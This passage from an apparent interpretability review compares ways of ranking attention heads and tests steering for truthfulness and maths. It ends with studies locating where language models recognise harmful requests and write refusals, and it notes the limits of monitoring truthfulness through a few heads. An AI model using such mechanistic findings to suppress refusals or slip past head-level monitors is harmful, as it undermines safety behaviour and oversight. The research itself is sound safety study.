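The researchers ranked heads by three scores. The patching score estimated each head's average indirect effect. The concept score used the same kind of similarity analysis as before, applied to eight abstract patterns written in English words, German words or symbols, with two answer formats. The brain score compared each head's outputs with electrical activity recorded from the front of people's scalps while they did a version of the task with icons. It was high if patterns that produced similar outputs in the head also produced similar signals in people.

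Pinier and colleagues then set the heads' outputs to zero in ranked order, starting from the top, and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the largest extra loss in accuracy for each ranking, averaged over the 17 models.

| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
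| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, out of 5,120, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Brain scores and patching scores were almost uncorrelated, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.017. Noise may partly explain the low correlation, since each brain score is based on only 28 comparisons between patterns. The removal experiment is better evidence that the brain ranking is a poor guide to which heads matter.

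The 20.7-point loss for concept heads is compatible with the finding that patching does not pick them out, because the two experiments measure different effects. Patching tests whether one head can restore performance on a task, whereas this experiment removes up to a thousand heads from a working model. A list that long may also include many heads with high patching scores. If the two rankings overlap more than expected by chance, as they did for word relations, removing concept heads deletes more of the causal heads than random removal does. Part of the loss could then come from heads that rank high on both lists.

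Pinier and colleagues also tested whether a drop in performance means the model has lost information about the pattern. Some of the brain-aligned heads in Llama-3.1-70B attended mainly to repeated symbols. Removing the 130 heads that best fitted this profile lowered the model's accuracy on the task from 70.5% to 65.0%. However, a linear classifier applied to 73 concept heads, most of them further downstream, still identified with 100% accuracy which of the eight patterns the prompt contained.

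The perfect score is limited evidence, because the classifier also scored 100% after a different removal that lowered task accuracy by 15 points. The classifier read 73 heads, which may have given it so much more information than it needed that a partial loss did not affect its score. A similarity score that compared each head's outputs across the two answer formats was more sensitive. It fell by 0.060 after the removal that lowered accuracy by 15 points, but rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427, after the removal of the repetition heads. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the repetition heads help with the task without supplying the concept heads' information about the pattern.

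The 15-point loss came from removing 130 "novelty heads", which attend to the symbol that appears only once, chosen from layers as close as possible to those of the repetition heads. Yet when the researchers removed novelty heads in order of how well they fitted that profile, the damage was usually less than from random removal. A head's layer therefore seems to matter a great deal. The random heads in the ranked experiments were not matched by layer, so some of the differences between the three rankings may be due to depth.

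### Related scores with separate top heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, addressed the problem of heads that rank high on both lists. They studied how 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, learn a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers had attributed this ability either to function-vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt identified by average indirect effect, or to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

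To score induction, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by the same sequence again. At each token in the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that came next in the first copy. The induction score is the average share of the head's attention that goes to that token.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by average indirect effect had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. These lists are short, about 20 heads in a model of 1,024, so unrelated rankings would have shared no heads in about ten of the twelve models. Each list's position in the other ranking is more informative. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads were about as high for average indirect effect. Among 1,024 heads, that is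 a rank between about 50 and 100, far above average but outside the top 20. Two scores can therefore be clearly related even when their top-K overlap is zero.

When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, the models got worse at learning from examples. They then repeated the experiment but spared any head in the top 2% for average indirect effect. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that scored high on both measures.

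This comparison gave function-vector heads an advantage because the researchers had chosen them for their effect on the same kind of task, although most of the test tasks were different. The order reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew.

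Induction heads and function-vector heads may be related through how they develop during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

### Routing scores and tied ranks

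Rankings agree more when the non-causal score includes some causal information. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of a formal proof. They used ablation to find a set of components sufficient to preserve the model's predictions. They then gave each head a routing score, the number of selected connections that pass through the head and control where the model attends.

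For each of nine tasks, researchers counted how many of the ten heads with the highest routing scores were also among the 100 heads with the largest effects when they intervened on one head at a time. About 9 of the 90 selections would overlap by chance. In an ordinary dense model, 31 overlapped when the researchers replaced each head's output with an average, and 32 when they patched in its output from another prompt. In a version trained with 75% of its weights set to zero, the counts were 46 and 39.

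These overlaps are three and a half to five times the chance level, but most of the selected heads in the dense model were outside the causal top 100. The chance level is also too low for a fair comparison, because the selected heads were concentrated in certain layers.

Ties can also inflate the overlap. Many heads had the same routing score, and Sheng and Fu broke ties by the order in which they had numbered the heads. This gave the top-ten lists of the dense and sparse models an average Jaccard index of 0.67 on prompts that both models solved. (The Jaccard index is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.) When they broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03, so almost all of the apparent agreement had come from the numbering. Scores that count things, such as connections or correct answers on a small test set, produce many ties, so an overlap figure based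 on them means little unless the researchers explain how they broke the ties.

### What these comparisons can show about probes

None of these head rankings uses a probe score. The concept and brain scores are correlational measures of how similar a head's outputs are across prompts. The induction score measures where a head attends, not what it outputs. The routing score is partly causal because it starts from components selected by ablation.

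The difference between a similarity score and a probe score could change the results considerably. In Llama-3.1-70B, Opiełka and colleagues found three heads that were among the ten most causal in every format. On multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads clustered by concept. But for the same concept, their outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero), which lowers the heads' similarity scores.

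A linear probe might not have this difficulty. Suppose a head outputs $u$ for antonyms and $-u$ for synonyms on open-ended prompts, and $v$ and $-v$ on multiple-choice prompts, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal. A probe with weights $u + v$ gives a positive result for antonyms and a negative one for synonyms in both formats. Probe scores could therefore place some function-vector heads near the top where the similarity analysis ranks them low, and the overlap with the causal ranking could be larger than in the table for the four models.

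Tiwari and colleagues started from a trained probe but ranked sparse-autoencoder features instead of heads. Their two rankings overlapped only slightly at the top, and the Spearman correlation over the full rankings was 0.10. Their probe also took the residual stream as input, not the output of a single head, so the result does not show how closely probe and causal rankings of individual heads would agree.

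## Does steering show that the heads which encode truthfulness also produce it?

Successful steering is only weak evidence that the heads which encode truthfulness also produce it. Many steering studies choose heads by probe score, so they test the probe ranking against behaviour more directly than the comparisons above. Editing the highest-scoring heads makes models answer more truthfully, but an optimised edit at random heads can work about as well. An edit may also change an answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

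### How an edit at a head works

Li and colleagues steered the $K$ heads with the highest probe accuracy. Their method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), changes the update for one layer to

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{l,h}\left(a^{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma^{l,h}\,\theta^{l,h}\right)$$

For each chosen head, $\theta^{l,h}$ is a vector of length 1 that points from false answers towards true ones, and $\sigma^{l,h}$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. For every other head, $\theta^{l,h}$ is zero. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, so $\alpha = 15$ moves each chosen head's output by 15 of these standard deviations. The researchers repeat the edit for each token the model generates.

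Li and colleagues had no theory to predict the best values for $K$, the number of heads, and $\alpha$, the steering strength, so they tried several on a small sample of questions. For LLaMA-7B, they settled on $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. Raising $\alpha$ improved the answers up to a point, after which the model replied "I have no comment" too often.

The edit adds the same vector to the residual stream at every step:

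$$\alpha \sum_{h} \sigma^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h}\, \theta^{l,h}$$

Li and colleagues point out that an engineer could build this vector permanently into the layer's weights. The vector does not include the head's output, $a^{l,h}$, so the edit would add the same vector even if a researcher set that output to zero. The head's past outputs supply the direction, and its output matrix carries the edit into the stream, but the edit does not depend on anything the head computes while the model is answering.

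### The results from 2023

Li and colleagues scored models on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of answers that were true by the share that were informative, so a model could not score well by declining to answer. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the answers. Steering raised the scores of two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna.

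The gain was much smaller when the models only ranked ready-made answers by probability. Alpaca ranked a true answer first on 27.8% of questions before steering and 31.9% after. Steering therefore changed Alpaca's written answers far more than its ranking of true answers over false ones. Greater caution explains little of the gain in Alpaca's written answers, because only about 2% of them were uninformative after steering. In Vicuna, however, steering raised that share from about 7% to 16%.

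On LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues also compared several directions and several ways of choosing where to edit, each at its best strength:

| Where they edited | Direction | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 30.5% |
| Heads with the highest probe accuracy | Random | 31.2% |
| Heads with the highest probe accuracy | The probe's weights | 34.8% |
| Heads with the highest probe accuracy | Class mean difference | 42.3% |
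| Single numbers with the largest weights in a joint probe | Class mean difference | 39.2% |
| All heads | Class mean difference | 35.4% |

Steering along the trained classifier's direction worked less well than steering along the mean difference, which is the head's average output on true answers minus its average on false ones. To see how this can happen, suppose a head outputs two numbers that both average 1 higher on true answers than on false ones, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first number and 0.1 in the second. The best classifier weights each number by its class difference divided by its variance, so it gives the second number 100 times the weight of the first. If later layers use only the first number, an edit along the classifier's weights has almost no effect, while an equally long edit along the mean difference has about 70% of the largest possible effect.

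Editing the selected heads worked better than editing all of them, by 42.3% to 35.4%. This suggests that limiting the edit helps, but it doesn't show that the probe identified the right heads, because another small set might have done as well. Li and colleagues don't claim to understand how the edit works inside the model.

### Optimised edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch applied ITI's edit to the 16 heads in Alpaca-7B with the highest probe accuracy, then to 16 random heads, and repeated the random test 16 times. Editing the probe-selected heads gave significantly better scores for true and informative answers (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

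That result is weaker evidence than it looks that the probe had found special heads, because the same recorded outputs determined both which heads to edit and which vector to add. The class mean difference can be noisy at heads with low probe accuracy, so an edit there could fail because the vector is bad, even if the location is fine.

To separate the two, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location. They paired true answers $y^+$ with false answers $y^-$ to the same question $x$, and trained the edit to minimise the average of

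$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi$ is the edited model's. The last term sets a target. With $\tau = 0.1$, the smallest value they used, the target is 5, which means making the true answer about 148 times more likely relative to the false one than it was before ($e^5 \approx 148$).

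In each layer, the trained edit adds

$$\left(c^l \cdot a^l\right) \sum_{h \in S} W_O^{l,h}\, b^{l,h}$$

to the residual stream. The set $S$ contains the chosen heads, and $b^{l,h}$ is a trained vector for each one. The vector $a^l$ joins the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and the trained weights $c^l$ turn it into a single number, the strength of the edit at that token.

As a benchmark, Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of edit without restricting which heads it could change. They describe this as fine-tuning the full model, though it changed only the attention output matrices. This unrestricted edit was far better than ITI at making answers both true and informative. Optimised edits at the 16 probe-selected heads did about as well as the unrestricted edit. In many cases, optimised edits at 16 random heads did too, even though the same random heads had done badly with ITI's edit.

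An optimiser that can adjust 16 heads may have enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test with one head at a time. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five matched the full benchmark, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If that proportion holds across the model, about 210 of its 1,024 heads would work equally well, although with a sample of 24 the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430. The other 19 heads fell short, so heads are not all interchangeable, at least for this training method.

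The geometry of the residual stream makes the result less surprising. Each head can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream. If this subspace is unrelated to the direction that most affects the answer, the best edit through the head has about $\sqrt{128/4096}$, or 18%, of the effect of an equally long edit in the ideal direction. Making the edit five or six times longer would compensate, if the effect keeps growing in proportion. A random vector at the same head would have only about 1.6% of the ideal effect. Optimising the vector therefore increases the effect far more than choosing a different head is likely to.

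Wang and Veitch restricted which heads the edit could change, but its strength still depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. This weakens the test, because an edit to a random head could draw on information from a neighbouring head that does encode truth. A vector of constant strength would have been a cleaner test.

The probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, although it was smaller than with ITI's edit. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" (the probabilities it gives to fixed answers) but not for what it writes. They caution that the evidence for this is not rigorous. Even if they are right, the probe ranking would be a poor guide to which heads to steer when the model generates text.

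### An existing route or a new one?

A defender of the probe ranking can object that an optimised edit may make the model produce true answers in a new way instead of revealing how it normally produces them. If so, successful steering at a random head shows only that later layers respond to a well-chosen vector, and the probe-selected heads could still be the ones that matter when the model runs without edits.

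Interventions sometimes produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network's activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had earlier given an example with activation patching. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers have since disputed how often such cases arise, and there is no ground truth in real networks about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

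In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) successfully used function vectors to steer a Qwen model to change verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They compared each vector with the change that occurs naturally at the same layer when the model gets a prompt with correct examples instead of shuffled ones. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

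At that size, steering achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. The vectors had very little effect when scaled down to the natural size. Copying the model's natural activation into one layer also produced less than 2% of the full patching effect. Shih and colleagues chose settings in which steering worked well, so the results don't show how common this is. But in these cases, steering did not work by recreating the model's normal state at that layer.

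They also describe an edit that does use an existing route. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves, writing it down after each one. They changed the internal value of one written state but left the visible text alone. In the two versions of the task, a Qwen model computed its next step from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after a random edit of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. Steering with a function vector produced the desired next state 64.3% of the time in the first version, but at most 13.4% of the vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the subspace that holds the state. Two edits can therefore affect the answer similarly while making very different changes inside the model.

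The best reply to the objection is that it applies to ITI's edit too. By the earlier formula for probe accuracy, the average outputs of LLaMA-7B's best head for true and false answers are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. ITI's best result on that model used a strength of 20, which moves the output at least ten times that distance. An edit this far outside the normal range could also open a new route, so ITI's success at probe-selected heads doesn't show that the model already used those heads to produce true answers. Anyone who uses the objection to defend the probe ranking against Wang and Veitch's result therefore also loses the steering evidence for that ranking.

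The reply doesn't explain why the probe-selected heads beat random ones with ITI's simpler edit. The class mean differences at the probe-selected heads may point in directions that later layers use to produce true answers, or the estimates at these heads may be less noisy. Wang and Veitch's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A useful follow-up would keep the edits within their natural range and compare heads in the same layer for which researchers can estimate the class difference equally well.

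An optimiser can't always find a vector that works, either. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters and 22 heads to solve number puzzles, in which it has to combine six numbers to reach a target and back up when it hits a dead end. By the end of the model's working, a probe could predict with an AUC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct, but steering did not reliably help. Among the head edits they compared on 256 puzzles, the best result from an optimised vector was five answers fixed and three broken. Steering all 22 heads along the probe's direction fixed three and broke seven.

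The tasks' different demands may explain the contrast with truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, Alpaca could often give a true answer already, so an edit only had to change which answer it wrote. A fixed vector can't supply the arithmetic for a puzzle the model has failed to solve. Nwadike and colleagues also studied a very small model trained for a single task, so their result may not carry over to larger models.

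### LoFiT and DEAL

If probe accuracy is a poor guide to where to steer, researchers can instead let training choose the heads. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, first attach a trainable scaling factor to every number in every head's output:

$$a^{l,h} \leftarrow (1 + A^{l,h}) \odot a^{l,h}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. They train the factors on the task, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero, and keep the heads for which $\lVert A^{l,h} \rVert$ is largest. They then discard the scaling factors and train a constant vector to add at each selected head.

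A large score means that rescaling the head helps the model do the task. This score differs from both a probe score and a causal score, because a head that contributes little to truthfulness in the original model might still be a convenient place to change it.

Yin and colleagues also trained vectors at random heads and at heads with high probe accuracy, which gives an independent check on Wang and Veitch. The vectors have constant strength, so information from other heads in the layer can't affect them. The table shows the share of TruthfulQA questions on which each model gave the true answer the highest probability.

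| Model | No steering | Probe-selected heads, ITI's vector | Random heads, trained vector | Probe-selected heads, trained vector | LoFiT heads, trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 29.7% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 32.7% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |

In all three models, steering with a trained vector at random heads worked much better than steering with ITI's vector at the heads selected by probe score. The choice of vector mattered more than the choice of heads, as the geometry would suggest.

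The choice of heads still had some effect. With trained vectors, the probe-selected heads beat random heads by 10.5 points in Llama 2-7B, but by only 1.5 and 2.2 points in the other two models. With about 800 questions, each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the two smaller gaps could be due to chance. These are multiple-choice scores, and Wang and Veitch also found a small advantage for probe-selected heads on such scores, so the two studies largely agree.

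Heads that LoFiT selected for other tasks were no better than random heads for truthfulness. In Llama 2-7B, training vectors at heads selected on TruthfulQA gave a TruthfulQA score of 58.1%, compared with 46.6% for random heads, 45.8% for heads selected for reasoning about altered facts, and 47.1% for heads selected for working out family relationships. The heads useful for truthfulness were therefore not just easy to steer for any purpose.

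*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), originally called DEAL, also chooses heads by what they encode but replaces the linear probe with a nonlinear classifier. For each head, it trains a small network that compresses the head's output into a sequence of discrete codes, and the training pushes the codes for true and false answers apart. Two further models learn which sequences are typical of true answers and which of false ones. The head's score is the AUC for separating true from false answers in new data by the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. This score still measures decodability and does not test the head's effect on behaviour.

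In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhan and colleagues found minimal overlap between the 48 heads with the highest linear scores and the 48 with the highest nonlinear scores. A head's rank by decodability can evidently depend on the kind of classifier as well as on the head.

DEAL also steered better than ITI. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.5%. ITI lowered this to 30.7%, and DEAL raised it to 41.9%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 38.6% without steering, 36.7% with ITI and 42.1% with DEAL. ITI's gains on the 2023 LLaMA models evidently don't carry over to every later model. Because DEAL also steers higher-scoring heads more strongly, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the choice of heads.

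### How COMPASS scores a head

In 2026, Dutta and colleagues proposed a score that estimates how steering each head would affect the model's first word. Their method, COMPASS, aims to improve answers to mathematics problems. They give a model each problem with an instruction to answer directly, record every head's output at the end of the prompt, and label the problem by whether the model answers correctly. For each head, the direction $\theta^{l,h}$ is the difference between its mean output on problems the model answers correctly and its mean output on those it answers incorrectly, scaled to length 1.

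As in ITI, one unit of steering strength adds the vector

$$d^{l,h} = \sigma^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h}\, \theta^{l,h}$$

to the residual stream. To convert the stream into logits, the model multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$. If later layers and the final normalisation had no effect, the edit would therefore change the logits by $W_U d^{l,h}$.

The next step is to decide which changes in the logits are desirable. Let $p_+$ list how often each token comes first in the model's correct answers, and let $p_-$ do the same for its wrong ones. The difference $\Delta p = p_+ - p_-$ is positive for tokens that more often begin correct answers. Multiplying each token's logit change by its entry in $\Delta p$ and adding up the results gives the score:

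$$s^{l,h} = \Delta p^{\top}\, W_U\, W_O^{l,h}\, \sigma^{l,h}\, \theta^{l,h}$$

Suppose "To" begins 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while "$" begins 10% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Their entries in $\Delta p$ are 0.4 and −0.4. If one unit of steering at a head raises the logit of "To" by 0.3 and lowers that of "$" by 0.1, and other tokens don't matter, the head's score is $0.4 \times 0.3 + (-0.4) \times (-0.1) = 0.16$. (These numbers are invented, but "To" and "$" are the tokens that Dutta and colleagues found to be typical of correct and incorrect answers.)

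The score resembles the attribution-patching estimate $g^{\top} W_O \delta$, with $W_U^{\top}\Delta p$ as the gradient. But COMPASS replaces the class mean difference $\delta$ with a vector in the same direction whose length is the head's standard deviation, so the score does not measure how far apart the class means are. A head that barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones can rank high if its output varies a lot and the direction favours the right first tokens.

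The estimate leaves out later layers, so Dutta and colleagues don't trust it to compare heads at very different depths. They steer only the top eight heads from a few neighbouring layers with high total scores. In one configuration for Llama-3.1-8B, all eight were in the last layer.

COMPASS raised that model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 66.8% to 83.7%. In one problem, half of 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half give 2 kg. The unsteered model answered "15 kg". The steered model began with "To find the total milk collected", worked through both halves, and got 45 kg. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the model write out its working, which the prompt had discouraged. Heads in the last layer can make that first "To" more likely without computing whether an answer will be right.

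Dutta and colleagues also steered the eight heads with the highest probe accuracy, as ITI does. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6%, though their main table gives the unsteered figure as 42.4%. Across three models and three problem sets, steering probe-selected heads lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 73.8%.

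The drop in accuracy on MATH-500 may be so large partly because every edit was strong. The strengths tested ran from 8 to 32, and a strength near zero would have left accuracy close to 40.8%. The result still shows that strongly editing a head can hurt the model's performance even when the head's probe accuracy is high. The labels record whether the model solved a problem, so the result is not direct evidence about honesty.

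Steering the heads that COMPASS selected raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.2 points, to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. Both the choice of heads and the direction seemed to matter, although the 4.2-point gain amounts to only 21 problems.

### What steering can show about location

Whether steering shows that a behaviour is located at a head depends on what "located" means, and Wang and Veitch describe a range of meanings. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is located at a head if an edit there can change it, and successful steering proves this by definition. In the strongest sense, the head is the only place that controls the behaviour, or is at least necessary for it. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require something close to the strongest sense, because otherwise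 the behaviour could change without any change in those heads. Steering can't establish this, because it adds a vector without testing whether the behaviour depends on the head's normal output.

A causal score doesn't necessarily identify the best place for an edit either, because the place where a model uses information may not be where its behaviour is easiest to change. Wang and Veitch cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, did not predict which MLP layer was best to edit when overwriting a stored fact.

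Steering is better evidence when the choice of heads makes a large difference under fair controls. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) steers a model that has to decide between conflicting instructions. It selects heads by direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head's output adds to the final logit without passing through later layers. Steering a random half of the heads worked substantially worse than steering the selected heads and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads the method left out was worse still, and in some settings worse than no steering. These results suggest that the selected heads have a particular role in resolving the conflict, but don't show that the edits reproduce what the heads normally do.

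Researchers can also combine steering with ablation. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) ranks heads by probe accuracy, then keeps only those whose removal lowers the behaviour score. Before steering begins, each remaining head has passed tests of both what it encodes and whether the behaviour depends on it. ITI's truthfulness results don't include the second test. They show that steering through heads with high probe scores can make a model's answers more truthful, but not whether those heads make its answers truthful without steering.

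## Are the heads that recognise harm the heads that produce refusal?

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the chat template suggested that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate steps. The two steps seem to depend mainly on different parts of a language model. The best evidence for this comes from comparisons of whole attention and MLP modules. There is less evidence about single heads, because the studies that rank heads for refusal did not also measure how accurately a probe could identify harmful requests from each head's output.

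### Scores for recognising harm and for writing refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and an instruct model made from it by post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In every layer, they scored the attention update (the sum of what the layer's heads add to the residual stream) separately from the MLP update.

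Their probe score is the AUC of a linear probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones using a single update. They average it over all layers, which gives each model one score for attention and one for MLPs.

To measure refusal, they convert the residual stream $x$ into logits partway through the model, as if it were already the final stream. They then compare a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $C$ typical of compliance:

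$$\mathrm{RES}(x) = \log\sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

Here $z_r(x)$ is the logit of token $r$. The result, the refusal evidence score, is the logarithm of the total probability of the refusal tokens divided by that of the compliance tokens. The refusal writing score of an update $u$ is the change it makes:

$$\mathrm{RWS}(u) = \mathrm{RES}(x + u) - \mathrm{RES}(x)$$

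Finally, Weng and colleagues subtract the average writing score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a module that pushes equally towards refusal on every prompt scores zero.

Suppose an MLP update raises the refusal evidence from −2 to 1 on a harmful prompt and from −6 to −5.5 on a harmless one. The writing scores are 3 and 0.5, a difference of 2.5. On the harmful prompt, the refusal tokens go from about one-seventh as likely as the compliance tokens to 2.7 times as likely.

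Like a causal score, the writing score concerns the output, but it involves no intervention and does not measure what later layers do with an update. An early attention update could therefore be essential for refusal and still have a writing score of zero.

### Attention updates reveal harm, and MLP updates write refusal

Harm was easier to decode from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Adding an early attention update to the residual stream also made harm easier to decode from the stream, while adding an MLP update had almost no effect or made it slightly harder. Weng and colleagues suggest that the MLP's signal may already be in the residual stream it takes as input.

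The order was reversed for refusal, where MLP updates summed over layers wrote more than attention updates did in all 18 instruct models. The largest contributions came near the end of the network.

Post-training changed refusal writing much more than harm recognition. It did not systematically raise the probe scores of attention or MLP modules, so base models already had a readable harm signal. MLP refusal writing rose in all 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, while attention refusal writing rose in only 12. The increase was specific to refusal, as the MLPs' effect on refusal words grew from 1.1 to 4.2 times their effect on matched lists of unrelated words. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP refusal writing before post-training and 64% after.

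One weakness is that the researchers gave the instruct models a chat template and measured them just before the answer, but measured the base models at the end of the plain input. When they repeated the comparison on six pairs with the same input and position, MLP writing still rose in all six, although its distribution over the layers varied. A second weakness is that converting the stream into logits works less well in early layers, which could make refusal writing seem to happen in later layers than it does. That problem affects base and instruct models alike, so it doesn't easily explain the shift between them.

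Harm recognition and refusal writing also happen at different times. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, probes could decode harm throughout the reasoning. The MLPs wrote only a weak refusal signal until the position just before the answer, where it jumped to a median of 16.8.

### Restoring the MLP updates

Weng and colleagues next tested whether the two steps are connected. They paired harmful prompts with benign ones and patched the attention updates of several layers from the run on one prompt into the run on the other. They then repeated the patch while restoring the MLP updates in a set of mostly later layers to their values from the unpatched run. If attention affects refusal through those MLPs, restoring their updates should remove most of the patch's effect.

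In three of the four models tested without reasoning, restoring the MLP updates removed most of the change in refusal evidence caused by patching. It removed 64% in Llama-3.1-8B when the patch came from a harmful prompt, 65% and 69% in Qwen3-8B for the two directions of patching, and 82% and 87% in Gemma4-12B. In Qwen3.5-9B, it removed only 19% and 11%.

Restoring almost anything late in the network might weaken an earlier patch, so Weng and colleagues ran two controls on the first three models. On new prompts, restoring MLP updates removed between 27% and 83% of the effect. Restoring the attention updates of the same layers removed 19% in Gemma4-12B and increased the effect in the other two models. This is good evidence that MLPs matter more than attention at that depth. The choice of MLP layers mattered less, since restoring a random set of later MLPs also removed between 30% and 84% of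 the effect. In one comparison on Gemma4-12B, the random set removed almost as much as the chosen set (84% against 87%).

The models' answers changed too. Out of 100 benign prompts, Gemma4-12B refused 14 in a normal run, 58 after the attention patch, and 16 when the researchers also restored the MLP updates. The counts for Qwen3-8B were 11, 39 and 14. Patches from benign prompts into harmful ones changed fewer answers. The patches hardly changed Qwen3.5-9B's answers in either direction, or any model's answers when it reasoned first.

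Attention therefore seems to help cause refusals even though it adds little refusal evidence directly. A head that recognises harm could have a large total effect in ordinary patching because it acts through later MLPs, yet have almost no direct effect on the output.

All of this evidence is about whole modules, not single heads. An attention update adds together the outputs of dozens of heads, and one of them might supply most of the harm signal. Heads can also cancel each other out, so if one writes 3 units of refusal and another writes −3, the module appears to write none. Weng and colleagues found similar cancellation between layers. In the instruct models, attention's negative writing was 1.2 times as large as its positive writing, compared with 0.32 times for MLPs. Some heads could therefore write refusal strongly even though attention as a whole does not.

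### Four ways to choose heads for refusal

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early ranking of heads for refusal, using ablation. Two later studies chose heads by how far their outputs push the residual stream in a particular direction. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) took that direction from a refusal probe, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took it from differences between class means. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chose heads by where they attend.

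| Study | Basis for choosing heads | Measure after the intervention | Controls | Graded answers after changing heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Change in next-token probabilities or last-layer activations under ablation | Share of harmful replies | Ablation of every head in turn; tests of general ability | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | Push along a refusal probe's direction | Score from the same probe; share of harmful replies | No random heads | Yes |
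| Son and colleagues | Push along a shared refusal direction | Push along the same direction | 20 samples of random heads | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Change in attention when the model skips its reasoning | Score from a refusal probe | Equal number of random heads in each layer | No |

### Heads whose ablation changes the answers

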